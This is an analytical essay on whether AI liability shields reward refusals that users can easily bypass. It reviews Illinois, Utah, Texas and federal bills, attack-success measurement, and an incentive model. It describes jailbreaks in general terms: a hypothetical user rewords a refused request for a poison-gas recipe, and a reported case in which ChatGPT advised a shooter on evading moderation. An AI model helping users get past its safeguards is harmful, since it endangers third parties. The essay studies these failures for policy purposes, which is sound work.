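# Do liability shields for AI safeguards reward refusals that are easy to bypass?

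## Refusals, other safeguards and liability for harm

A liability shield is a legal rule that removes or limits a company's liability if the company meets stated conditions. Some laws and bills offer shields to developers of AI models in return for safety measures, such as a safeguard in the product or a published safety protocol. A developer might earn this protection with a measure that does very little. Refusals, which are replies in which a model declines a request, are the measure outsiders notice most easily. Models refuse because of their training or because of instructions the developer places before the user's text.

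Suppose a user asks a chatbot in plain words how to make a poisonous gas at home, and the model refuses. The user then disguises the request, and the model answers. A week later, the user's neighbor is in the hospital. She sues the developer, whose lawyers present the log of the first exchange in court. The log is weak evidence of protection, because the refusal held only until the user tried again. Refusal theater is a name for refusals like this one, which users, courts or regulators can see but which give little protection against anyone who tries to get past them.

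OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has already cited refusal counts in court. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and OpenAI has asked for the dismissal of the lawsuits that followed. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) relays the company's account of the chat logs, in which ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI's main legal argument is that it had no duty to warn the police. A refusal count like this is hard to interpret because it doesn't show how many other prompts the model answered or what those answers contained. Mother Jones found that ChatGPT had given the shooter advice on avoiding OpenAI's moderation. OpenAI says that after a run of cautious replies she complained about the newer version, said she would use another AI model,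 and cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90 percent. If that is right, the refusals did affect her, though perhaps only by leading her to use a different model.

### What each safeguard does, and who can see it

A safeguard is any measure a developer takes to stop a model from causing harm, and refusals are only one kind. Developers start training refusals with human feedback. People rate a model's outputs, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. Developers then attack their own model and train it to withstand the attacks that worked. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method is weak because developers need an example of a failure before they can train against it. Attackers keep finding new jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. One crowdsourcing project collected more than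 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Many current models resist most of the well-known methods, so the disguise in the neighbor's case would probably have to be fairly new.

A classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that filters requests or answers and blocks the harmful ones. An attacker who has talked the model into answering still has to get the answer past this filter. Bengio and colleagues rate filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but note that they require extra computing and that some attacks defeat them. Developers can also monitor how people use a model and close accounts that show signs of malicious use. Monitoring misses some misuse, and enforcement sometimes affects researchers who are probing the model for good reasons. A banned user may also sign up again. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account in June 2025, eight months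 before the attack, and she later created a second one.

Anyone with a web browser can see a refusal. A classifier's block often looks much the same, or like an answer that breaks off, and the user can rarely tell which system was responsible. Users cannot see monitoring, and a ban is visible mainly to the person banned. Some protection does not look like a safeguard. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had a less capable model answer queries on some topics, as the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A court or regulator that relies on what it can observe will therefore see mostly refusals, and it will not learn how strong they are unless someone tries to bypass them.

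Most of these safeguards do not work for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Users run such models on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor their use or ban them, and can train the models to stop refusing.

### Measuring protection

Testers measure protection by red-teaming, which means having people or programs attack a system with permission. The usual result is an attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that produce the harmful output. The number depends heavily on the rules of the test: how skilled the attackers are, who grades the answers, how many tries each attack gets. The effect of extra tries is easy to work out. If every try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

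1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try has a 5 percent chance of success, an attacker who gets ten tries succeeds 40 percent of the time, and one who gets fifty succeeds 92 percent of the time. These figures assume that tries are independent. In practice, attackers learn from failure, which raises the success rate, and some requests may never work, which lowers it. Still, a developer could truthfully report either 5 percent or 40 percent for the same safeguard, so a statute that named a rate without the number of tries would mean very little. Bengio and colleagues plot self-reported ten-try success rates from developers for models released between May 2024 and August 2025. The rates, which cover only one type of attack, fell over that period but were still fairly high at the end of it.

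Over-refusal is the opposite error, blocking or declining harmless requests. To measure it, testers collect harmless questions, including some that resemble dangerous ones (a toxicology student asking how a gas damages the lungs), and report the share that the system blocks or declines. Attack success and over-refusal rates are meaningful only together, because a model that declined everything would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless. The rate at which a model declines plainly worded dangerous requests is the easiest to collect, but a court can learn the least from it about how the model handles a determined user.

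### What the neighbor would have to prove

Whether the neighbor can recover money from the developer depends on which legal rule applies, and the rules differ mostly in what she must prove. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, so she must show that the developer owed her a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused her injury. She might prove that the developer's own testers had bypassed the refusals with the same kind of disguise, and that the company released the model without a classifier it had already built. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay because its model supplied the recipe, however careful the company had been. Product liability makes a seller liable for a defective product, sometimes with no proof of fault. The alleged defect here would be the chatbot's design, because its refusals can be bypassed by lightly rewording a request.

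Recklessness means consciously disregarding a serious risk. It is harder to prove than negligence because the neighbor has to show what people inside the company knew. Ramakrishnan recounts a complaint against OpenAI by the estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide. The estate alleges that the chief executive, Sam Altman, "personally overruled" safety staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. Proof of such a decision would help a plaintiff show recklessness. A company that had never tested its model would leave much less evidence of what its staff knew.

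Legislatures can shield developers from liability in several ways. A safe harbor protects conduct that meets stated conditions, so if the condition is a published safety protocol and the developer published one, the neighbor's claim fails. An affirmative defense also defeats the claim, but the developer has to raise it and prove the facts, perhaps by producing the refusal policy it applied on the day the model gave out the recipe. A rebuttable presumption gives weaker protection. A court might presume from an auditor's certificate that the developer took reasonable care, but the neighbor could rebut this with test results showing that the disguised request worked nine times in ten. Presumptions can also favor the injured party. Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a user's suicide, a jury should be free to infer negligence from the behavior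 alone. A more aggressive version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful.

Each device needs a condition, and the wording of that condition determines how much a weak refusal helps the developer. A developer meets a presence condition by showing that a safeguard, policy or document exists, such as a written policy for refusing requests about chemical weapons. A performance condition requires a measured result, such as an independent tester getting harmful answers in fewer than 2 percent of attempts at a fixed level of effort. A duty to test the model before release is a presence condition, although it sounds like a performance condition, because a developer that runs the test, does badly and files the results has complied. "Reasonable safeguards" could be either, depending on whether the judge asks for attack results. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026)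 proposes that courts treat an AI system's safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. This proposal is ambiguous in the same way, because "architecture" can mean a list of components or a record of how well they performed.

### Liability when there is no shield

Even without a shield, the neighbor might not win a lawsuit. Ramakrishnan writes that, under existing law, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability (liability for civil wrongs) that clearly applies to AI developers. Even under negligence, he finds it unclear how much a developer should owe for misuse it could foresee. Courts have often declined to hold sellers liable for what their customers do; a car dealer, for example, has no duty to find out whether a buyer has a valid license. Ramakrishnan rejects as indefensible the view, apparently held by some people in the AI industry, that developers should owe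 nothing for misuse. He gives the case of a developer that failed to install readily available monitoring that would have detected a user's distress before a suicide.

Ramakrishnan is just as doubtful about strict liability for misuse. If a model taught coding so well that a novice learned to break into a crypto wallet and emptied it, a general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft. He expects virtually every court to reject that. He also objects that too much liability could produce over-refusal, because a developer that must pay whenever someone misuses information about drug dosages has reason to make its model "clam up" far more often than is good for users. Defenders of strict liability, including the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, answer that governments can subsidize the benefits of AI separately. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not remove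 the developer's reason to block each particular risky answer. That seems right, since the developer would receive the subsidy whether or not the model answered the question about dosages.

Product liability law is moving faster, though no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida let product claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies survive a motion to dismiss, a ruling that Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* describes as a turning point. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) explains that the reasoning in this line of cases allows plaintiffs to challenge a chatbot's design, including a lack of safeguards, rather than the ideas it expresses. Character Technologies agreed to settle in January 2026, so its case is unlikely to give a final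 answer. The next ruling may come from California, where a court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI in February 2026, according to the National Law Review. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that disputes in negligence claims over such violence will be about causation and the facts of each case.

The suits most like the neighbor's are those over misuse by someone other than the plaintiff. Mondaq's *How will courts address potential liability against AI companies* describes a suit over sexualized images that unnamed users had prompted, in which the plaintiff sued only the developer, xAI. Martin (2026), in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, reported that the widow of a man who died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave advice on carrying out the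 attack. In response to a suit over the shooting, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Plaintiffs also face older obstacles, which Peter Henderson listed in Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023): the First Amendment may protect a model's output as speech, plaintiffs will struggle to show that the developer knew of the specific misuse, and a developer can argue that a user who bypassed its safeguards broke the causal link. Henderson also wrote that Section 230, the federal law that protects online platforms from liability for what others post, "might incentivize a more hands-off approach to safety," because the more a developer shapes what its model says, the weaker its claim to immunity. This was his inference about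 a law that was not designed for AI, and Justice Gorsuch had already suggested that generative AI would probably fall outside its protection.

### The claim in three links

The claim that liability shields reward easily bypassed refusals depends on several premises, and it fails if any of them is false. The first is that the legal texts protect developers for having a safeguard, whether or not it works. Statutes would confirm this if a developer could meet their conditions with a document or a feature, however easily an attacker could defeat it. Conditions that require a measured result would count against the premise, as would courts that read a word like "reasonable" as requiring proof of effectiveness.

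A law that credits refusals could reward weak safeguards only if models can refuse plain requests and still fail under attack. Systems with nearly identical refusal rates and very different attack success rates would be good evidence that this happens. If refusal rates turned out to predict resistance to attack reliably, a law that credited refusals would also be crediting protection, and the concern would largely disappear.

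Developers must also respond to the shield by putting their effort into what the law credits. The most convincing evidence of this would compare spending, staffing or test results before and after a shield took effect, ideally with developers outside the shield as a control group. Evidence against it would be a developer that kept strengthening classifiers and monitoring that didn't help it in court, and there is some reason to expect that some developers would. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that the reputational harm from lawsuits deters companies more than the money they lose, although a shield that ended cases early would also keep embarrassing documents out of public view. The size of the response should also depend on how much liability a shield removes, which developers can only guess while the duty question remains open.

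There is no direct evidence on this last link because no AI shield has been in force long enough for a before-and-after comparison. For now, the argument has to rely on incentive theory and on industries where liability shields have existed for decades.

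## What AI liability shields require of developers

Whether a weak refusal can qualify a developer for any protection depends first on the shield's wording. Lawmakers in Illinois, Utah, Texas and the US Senate have written shields for AI companies with very different conditions. Some require little more than publishing documents on a website. Others also require the company to test its product, follow its own policy or keep a working safeguard in place. None sets a numerical standard for safeguards, such as a maximum attack success rate.

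### Illinois SB 3444

An Illinois bill drew the harshest criticism. In February 2026, state senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which would have freed developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms." The bill defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train or had a computing cost above $100 million. A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

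The neighbor in the hospital could have sued as before, because one injury is far below the threshold. If someone had used the same recipe as a weapon in a subway station and injured 100 people, the shield could have covered all their claims.

To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must also have published a safety and security protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published a transparency report at release. The protocol is a "high-level summary" of how the developer manages the risk of critical harm. It covers testing procedures, the thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, cybersecurity, and monitoring plans. For safeguards such as refusals and classifiers, the developer must summarize its mitigations and "how the developer assesses the effectiveness of those mitigations."

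That clause requires a method of measuring effectiveness but no particular result. A developer could meet it by writing that ten testers will attack its refusals for a week before each release and then running that test, even if the testers get dangerous answers in 40 percent of their attempts. The developer's transparency report must summarize the results of its assessments and the steps it took to address any risks, so the 40 percent figure might become public, but the shield does not depend on the figure being low. The plaintiffs' best reply would be that releasing the model after such a test was reckless.

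To qualify for the shield under SB 3444, a developer would have had to follow its protocol as well as write one. A developer that promised a week of test attacks on its model and then skipped them would have lost the shield. But the developer chose what to promise, and had to keep the promise only "prior to the release." The protocol had to describe how the developer would monitor for critical harm once the model was in use, yet a developer that stopped monitoring a month after release would still have met the condition. Outside testing was also optional, because the protocol only had to cover "whether and how" the developer would use third parties.

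SB 3444 also lets a developer skip the protocol and the report for a new model if it does not reasonably foresee any material difference in capability or risk between that model and one it evaluated earlier in a similar way. If an update unexpectedly weakened a model's refusals, the developer could therefore release it without a new evaluation and keep the shield. A developer could also qualify for the shield by complying with another state's "substantially similar" safety framework.

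A developer that has already produced a similar protocol has two other ways to comply. It is "deemed to have complied" if it agrees to be bound by the safety and security requirements under Article 56 of the European Union's AI Act, which deals with codes of practice. It can also sign an agreement with a federal agency. The agreement must give the agency access to the developer's models for research and evaluation, and must let the government release information about evaluations of public models. SB 3444 names no agency, but the description fits the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. Government testers might well find that a model's refusals were weak, but the developer would keep its shield because the bill requires only the agreement, regardless of the test results. The drafting is so loose that a developer might even argue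 that signing also removes the exception for recklessness in the same subsection, though a court would probably reject that reading.

Finally, the developer may make "appropriate redactions" to both documents to protect model security, trade secrets and proprietary information, and it does not have to explain them. These redactions might hide from the public how the company tests its refusals.

In Munis (2026), *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, two liability scholars criticized the shield. Anat Lior of Drexel University said the law typically ignores a defendant's state of mind when the activity is highly dangerous, so a shield that only intent or recklessness can defeat sets the bar "very low." Gabriel Weil, who defends strict liability, called the publication duty a very weak requirement in exchange for near-total protection. Weil's opposition is expected, since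 he has worked with legislators on bills that would increase developers' liability, but his description of the exchange fits the shield's text.

### What Illinois enacted instead

OpenAI supported SB 3444 in the spring of 2026. A spokesperson said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses have the technology. Anthropic came out against the bill in April. Its head of state government relations, Cesar Fernandez, told Munis that transparency legislation should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability."

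In May OpenAI changed course. OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," according to a report from the news outlet Transformer reproduced in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). She said the company had backed the bill because it moved toward a common national approach, and that some people had mistaken its silence about the shield for an endorsement. This explanation is partly plausible, but the shield was the bill's first operative provision and hard to overlook. The bill's official history, *AI Model Safety* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), shows that the Senate kept extending the committee deadline, then sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, and it lists no later action.

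By then the Senate had chosen another bill. SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 on May 21 and the House by 110 to 0 on May 27, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Cunningham, who had filed SB 3444, became a co-sponsor. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on July 6, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its main duties begin on January 1, 2028. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must then publish and follow a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first US law to require such audits.

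SB 315 contains no liability shield. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under it, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An injured person cannot sue for a breach of the act itself but can still sue for negligence, because the act's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law." A similar earlier bill, SB 3261, would also have made developers liable for some harms to children, but SB 315 has no such provision.

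The audit improves on SB 3444, but it measures compliance rather than protection. The auditor sees the unredacted documents and cannot have a financial interest in the developer or receive a fee that depends on the findings. The audit report must cover whether the developer "substantially complied" with the act's framework and disclosure duties, any material deviations, and the developer's internal controls. If the developer promised in its framework to spend a week on attacks against the model's refusals, the auditor would check that the developer spent the week on them, but nothing requires the auditor to attack the model. The framework must describe how the developer reviews the adequacy of its mitigations before deployment, but the developer decides what is adequate.

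SB 315 also deems a developer compliant if it follows a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the federal standard must require audits at least as rigorous as those in Illinois, a condition that California and New York do not set. The Illinois rules on redaction are also stricter. A developer must describe and justify its redactions, as far as secrecy permits, and keep the redacted text for five years. Because the act grants no immunity, a developer with a thin framework could still face the neighbor's lawsuit, and could at most offer the framework as evidence that it had been careful.

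### The RISE Act and professional users

The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, introduced by Senator Cynthia Lummis, comes closer than any other federal bill to granting immunity purely in exchange for documents. It applies when a licensed professional uses an AI product to serve a client and the product makes an error. If a doctor relied on a model that gave the wrong dose, the injured patient could not sue a developer that had met the bill's conditions. The bill would not affect the neighbor's claim, because the person who obtained the recipe was not a professional serving a client.

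The developer must publish two documents before deployment and keep them current. A model card describes the training data, evaluation methods, performance metrics, limitations and safeguards against errors, and it must be at least as rigorous as those of the developer's industry peers. A model specification contains the instructions that shape the model's behavior, including the hidden text it receives before the user's first message, any document that guides its training, and the directions given to people who rate its answers. Readers could use the specification to see which requests the developer told the model to refuse, but not how often those refusals fail. The developer must also give professionals clear documentation of known limitations and failure modes.

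The RISE Act requires developers to publish measurements, while SB 3444 requires only a summary of them. The scores do not affect whether a product qualifies for the RISE Act's shield. The act has the strictest limits on redaction of any of these texts, because developers may withhold only trade secrets unrelated to safety and must justify each redaction in writing.

Immunity does not cover recklessness or willful misconduct. It also lapses if the developer fails to update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a "new and material failure mode," and the omission causes a later injury. A company that learned its model often misread one kind of lab result could keep its immunity by warning doctors in time, without repairing the model, unless leaving the flaw in place was reckless.

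There is a reasonable argument for this condition. A warning can prevent an honest user's mistake, since a doctor who knows about the flaw can check the lab results herself, and the bill's findings stress that professionals are obliged to understand the tools they use. But a warning does not stop someone who wants the dangerous answer, so the same condition would make little sense for a shield against liability for misuse.

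### Texas and the credit for finding a violation

Texas's defenses cover a narrower kind of liability. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. DLA Piper's *Texas adopts the Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) explains that the act prohibits certain uses of AI, such as intentionally inciting self-harm, violence or crime. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and only after giving the company 60 days to cure the violation. Penalties run up to $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot cure. The act gives injured people no right to sue. Its defenses apply when the attorney general seeks a penalty or an injunction, so they would not apply to the neighbor's negligence claim.

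One defense protects a company that discovers a violation through testing, "including adversarial testing or red-team testing." This wording avoids one of the problems in SB 3444, because the defense helps only a company that tested its product hard enough to find a violation. The quoted language does not require the company to fix what it found, although the 60-day period gives it a strong reason to. The defense has limited reach because several of the act's prohibitions depend on intent, so a developer whose refusals failed by accident would seldom have violated the act.

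DLA Piper lists substantial compliance with a recognized risk management framework as another defense. The main example is the generative AI profile published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency. The clause ends with the words "an internal review process," which suggests that the company's own review must also have uncovered the violation. Without that requirement, a company could defend itself by showing only that it had sound procedures.

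### Utah's defense for mental health chatbots

Utah has gone further than the other states in setting conditions for particular products. Section 58-60-118 of the Utah Code, *Mental health chatbots*, gives suppliers of these chatbots an affirmative defense. To use it, a supplier must have created, maintained and implemented a written policy, filed it with a state agency, and kept documentation on the underlying model, the training data and its efforts to ensure safety. The supplier must also show that it was following every part of the policy when the problem occurred, whereas SB 3444 did not require proof of adherence after release.

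The policy must describe fifteen procedures, such as involving licensed therapists in development, responding in real time to a risk of physical harm, and regularly reviewing safety and efficacy. The most demanding is testing, before release and regularly afterward, to ensure that the chatbot's output poses "no greater risk" to a user than therapy with a licensed therapist. This is the closest that any shield now in force comes to a performance condition. The test compares outcomes, so a chatbot that users could coax into encouraging self-harm would presumably fail.

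But the section gives no method for measuring that risk, and much depends on how the supplier words its policy. A supplier that commits to withdrawing any version that fails the comparison would forfeit the defense by leaving a failed version online. If it commits only to running the tests every quarter and reviewing the results, it could comply even with a chatbot that did badly. The statute has no step for the agency to approve or reject a policy, so a vague one could stay on file until someone challenged it. Reviews of the chatbot "may include internal or external audits," so the supplier can decide whether to have outside checks.

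The defense is also much narrower than its name suggests. It applies only to actions under two provisions of Utah's professional licensing law, which cover unlawful and unprofessional conduct, such as practicing without a license. It would not apply if an injured user sued for negligence.

### Utah's safe harbor for image generators

Utah's HB 276, *Artificial Intelligence Modifications* (2026), allows people to sue a service that generates fake intimate images of them without their consent. The bill counts giving the image to the user who requested it as distribution, a situation similar to the one in the suit against xAI over sexualized images. A plaintiff can win an injunction and attorney fees without proving actual damages, and each distribution is a separate violation.

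A service escapes liability if it proves that it met several conditions. It must not advertise itself as a tool for making such images. It must have a published written policy that bans them, includes "reasonable safeguards designed to prevent" them and sets out a procedure for handling reports. It must have followed that policy in the case at hand, published a general description of its safeguards, and acted promptly after receiving notice. It must also run a consent system that checks with reasonable accuracy the identity of the person depicted before it hands over an image.

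Under HB 276, a service can qualify even when a fake image got through, if it had no actual knowledge of the problem, its consent system was "operating as designed," and it reasonably relied on the information the system gave it. The second condition is generous to developers, because a poorly designed system can still operate as designed. But the court must consider whether the safeguards are consistent with widely accepted industry standards, whether the company updates them regularly, and whether they include technical measures to detect and prevent fake images. It must also consider whether they include reasonable measures to ensure that users "are not attempting to circumvent the safeguards." A service whose image refusals could be bypassed by light rewording, and which never checked for users trying this, would have trouble with that factor. Of all these texts, HB 276 deals most directly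 with easily bypassed refusals.

Even so, none of the factors for image generators measures how often the safeguards work. HB 276 does include such a factor for online platforms. A court deciding whether a platform responded to complaints in good faith must consider "the effectiveness of the platform's proactive measures."

A service does not need the consent system if its policy and reasonable technical safeguards "categorically prevent" the generation of intimate images. Taken literally, the phrase sets a very high standard, since a single successful jailbreak would show that the safeguards did not meet it. A court might instead read it as describing a service that tries to block all such images and allows no exceptions for consent. On that reading, a refusal that fails fairly often could still qualify if the judge found it reasonable.

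The procedure favors the services. A plaintiff must plead specific facts, including dates and communications, showing that the safe harbor does not apply. If the complaint falls short twice, the court must dismiss the case for good and order the plaintiff to pay the company's attorney fees for the second motion. Most facts about a safeguard's weaknesses are in the company's files, and the published description can stay general to avoid helping attackers. But the pleading requirement is easier to meet than it seems, because one of the listed facts is that the service distributed an image of the plaintiff without obtaining her consent, which she will usually know. The company then has to prove that it met the conditions, which it can do by motion before trial.

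Cabrera (2026) reported in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* that the House passed HB 276 unanimously. Its sponsor, Representative Ariel Defay, said the bill came out of work with the state's AI policy office and industry, including discussions of liability protections against frivolous lawsuits. The bill then passed the Senate. The enrolled copy, which goes to the governor, sets an effective date of January 1, 2027 and does not record a signature.

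### The efficacy test that Utah dropped

Another Utah bill of the same session would originally have required suppliers of companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, to measure whether their safeguards worked. Representative Doug Fiefia introduced HB 438, *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2026), in January. Suppliers would have needed safety protocols to recognize users who were, for example, suicidal or becoming dependent on the chatbot, and to respond without making things worse. Every quarter, they would have had to publish an assessment of how well the protocols detected and handled these situations, with a detailed description of the method. From May 2027 they would also have had to commission an independent assessment or give outside researchers reasonable access. A state office could have audited the disclosures.

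These duties required suppliers to measure and publish, but the bill set no score they had to reach. Its defenses were less demanding. A supplier that missed a particular crisis would not have committed a violation if it had implemented its protocols in good faith, applied them consistently, and could show "a concerted effort" to use effective measures. A chatbot not designed or marketed as a companion would have been exempt from the whole chapter if it had protocols "reasonably designed to" refuse users' attempts to form a sustained personal relationship with it. This exemption is the clearest case of a legislature offering protection in return for refusals, but its wording covers how the refusals are designed and doesn't mention how often they work.

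The disclosure rules contained an even weaker shield. The supplier would have faced no enforcement action under the consumer protection section if its chatbot disclosed throughout the conversation that it was an AI. That section included bans on exposing minors to harmful material and selling their personal data. On its face, then, constant disclosure could have excused conduct that it did nothing to prevent. This may have been a drafting error, since an exemption from the neighboring disclosure rules would have made more sense.

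By late February, the bill had passed the House, and the speaker had said that the House would "for sure" go ahead with it, according to Cabrera. The fourth substitute for HB 438, which Senator John D. Johnson proposed on March 5, no longer included the efficacy assessments or independent evaluations. It instead required an annual report listing the company's methods for dealing with suicidal users and the number of times its chatbot had referred someone to crisis services. Like the refusal count that OpenAI cited over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the referral count leaves out conversations in which the chatbot should have responded this way but did not.

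In other respects the substitute was stricter. It dropped the exception for good-faith failures and required the operator to prevent its chatbot from encouraging suicide, self-harm or harm to others. A company that wanted the safe harbor had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it qualified, a higher standard of proof than civil defendants normally face. The substitute left the standards for chatbots to the Governor's Office of Economic Opportunity, which could write them on matters such as "design features that prevent" a chatbot from returning a user's attempts to start a relationship. The office could have required test results or accepted a checklist. It is uncertain whether the substitute became law.

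### The conditions side by side

| Text | What earns protection | Is a result measured? | Who checks | What defeats the shield | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Published protocol and report; following the protocol before release | Summary of test results; no required level | A court, after the harm | Intent or recklessness; not following the protocol before release | Back in committee since May 22, 2026 |
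| Illinois SB 315 | Nothing; it contains no shield | Annual audit of compliance | Independent auditor; attorney general | Not applicable | Signed; in effect January 1, 2027, audits from 2028 |
| RISE Act | Published model card, instructions and known failure modes | Published metrics; no required level | A court | Recklessness; willful misconduct; harm from a late update | Introduced in 2025 |
| Texas act | Finding a violation through testing; following a risk framework | No required level | Attorney general, then a court | Failure to prove the defense | In force since January 1, 2026; state enforcement only |
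| Utah section 58-60-118 | Filed policy that the supplier implements and follows | Testing against the risk of human therapy | State agency receives the policy; a court or agency decides the case | Breach of the supplier's own policy | In force; licensing actions only |
| Utah HB 276 | Policy, reasonable safeguards, consent system, prompt response | No rate; the court considers circumvention | A court, possibly before trial | Unreasonable safeguards; ignoring a notice | Passed; effective date January 1, 2027 |
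| Utah HB 438, as introduced | Good-faith protocols; for other chatbots, a design that refuses companionship | Efficacy assessment; no required level | Outside evaluators; state office | Bad faith or inconsistent use of the protocols | Replaced by later versions |
| Utah HB 438, fourth substitute | Meeting standards that a state office may write | Depends on the standards | State office; attorney general | Lack of clear and convincing evidence | Proposed March 5, 2026; outcome uncertain |

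The premise that shields protect developers for having a safeguard, whether or not it works, only partly fits these texts. It best fits the RISE Act, which requires little more than publishing the right documents, and SB 3444, which also required developers to keep their own promises until release. The shields in force in Texas and Utah demand more, giving credit for finding violations, carrying out a policy and testing against a benchmark. They also protect developers from much less, since neither covers private negligence suits. The failure of SB 3444 also counts against the premise. Its shield, which set weak conditions for the gravest harms, did not get out of committee, and the company that had supported the bill disowned the shield.

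A duty to follow one's own policy is only as strict as the policy. Under Utah's chatbot defense, a supplier that promised to block 99 percent of attacks but blocked 97 percent would have broken its policy and lost its protection, while one that promised to "test regularly and make improvements" could block half and keep it. SB 3444 had the same flaw. A legislature could correct this by setting minimum requirements for the policy, and Utah's comparison with human therapy is a rough attempt to do that.

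Much depends on how judges read "reasonable safeguards designed to prevent" harm in HB 276. Suppose an image generator refuses plain requests but produces the images nine times out of ten when the requests are reworded. The plaintiff would argue that no reasonable company relies on such a refusal, and that the court has to consider circumvention. The company would answer that it designed the refusal to prevent these images, and that its competitors' refusals fail in the same way. The factor on industry standards would help the company, because a weakness that every developer shares can look like accepted practice. If the plaintiff's argument prevailed, HB 276 would work as a performance condition even though it sets no numerical threshold. The plaintiff would still need evidence of the failure rate, either from the company's red-team results or from an expert with enough access to test the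 system before the judge rules on the company's motion.

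## How a shield changes what a developer builds

A shield's wording affects safety only if it changes what developers build. Economists have modeled similar choices in studies of workplace bonuses and accident law, and their reasoning is easiest to follow with an invented example.

A developer is about to release a model that someone could use to cause $100 million of harm. With no safeguards, the chance of that harm is 10 percent. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests costs $1 million and lowers the chance only to 8 percent, because most people who intend harm will reword the request and try again. For another $3 million, the developer can add robust layers, such as classifiers and monitoring that still work when a user disguises a request. These lower the chance to 2 percent.

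In the first case, the developer has to pay for any harm its model causes, however careful it was. It minimizes the sum of safeguard costs and expected damages (the damages multiplied by their probability). With no safeguards, the total is 10 percent of $100 million, or $10 million. With refusals alone, it is $1 million in safeguard costs plus $8 million in expected damages, or $9 million. With refusals and robust layers, it is $4 million plus $2 million, or $6 million, so the developer builds both.

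Now the legislature passes a shield with a presence condition that refusals satisfy. Having no safeguards still costs the developer $10 million, but refusals alone now cost only $1 million, because the shield removes the damages. Building both would remove the same damages but cost $4 million, so the developer builds only refusals. It saves $5 million compared with full liability, while the expected harm rises from $2 million to $8 million and falls entirely on the victims. The total cost to society of safeguards and harm rises by $3 million.

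### Rewards for the task that is easy to measure

The example is a version of an employment problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. An employer wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. Critics of paying teachers according to test scores, for example, argue that teachers will drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a South Carolina teacher who in 1989 gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

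In the simplest version of their model, a worker spends effort t₁ on a task that the employer cannot measure and t₂ on one that it can. The employer pays a bonus b for each unit of measured effort. Both tasks are equally tiring, so the worker's cost C depends only on total effort, and the worker maximizes

b × t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

If a worker earns any bonus for the task that can be measured, all of the worker's effort goes into that task, because the same effort on the unmeasured one earns nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a homeowner who hires a contractor and can measure whether the job is finished on time but not the attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, the homeowner should pay a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality. This assumes that people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks. By the same logic, a legislature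 that can't measure how hard refusals are to bypass might do better to offer no shield than one that rewards refusals.

Unlike a bonus that grows with output, a shield is all or nothing, so a developer that already qualifies gains nothing by adding more refusals. The theory therefore predicts that the developer will do only enough to qualify, and it gives no reason to expect a shield to cause over-refusal.

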